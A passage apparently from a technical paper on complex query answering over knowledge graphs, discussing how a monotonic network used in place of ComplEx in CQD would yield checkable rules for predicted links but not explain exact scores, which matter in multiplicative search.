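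None of these guarantees covers ComplEx, the predictor behind CQD's published results. If a query answering system used a monotonic network for its atoms instead, every predicted link in a witness would come with a rule that a user could check. The rule would explain why the link's score passed the cutoff, but not why it was 0.6 rather than 0.9. In a search that multiplies scores, that difference can decide which entity becomes the witness.
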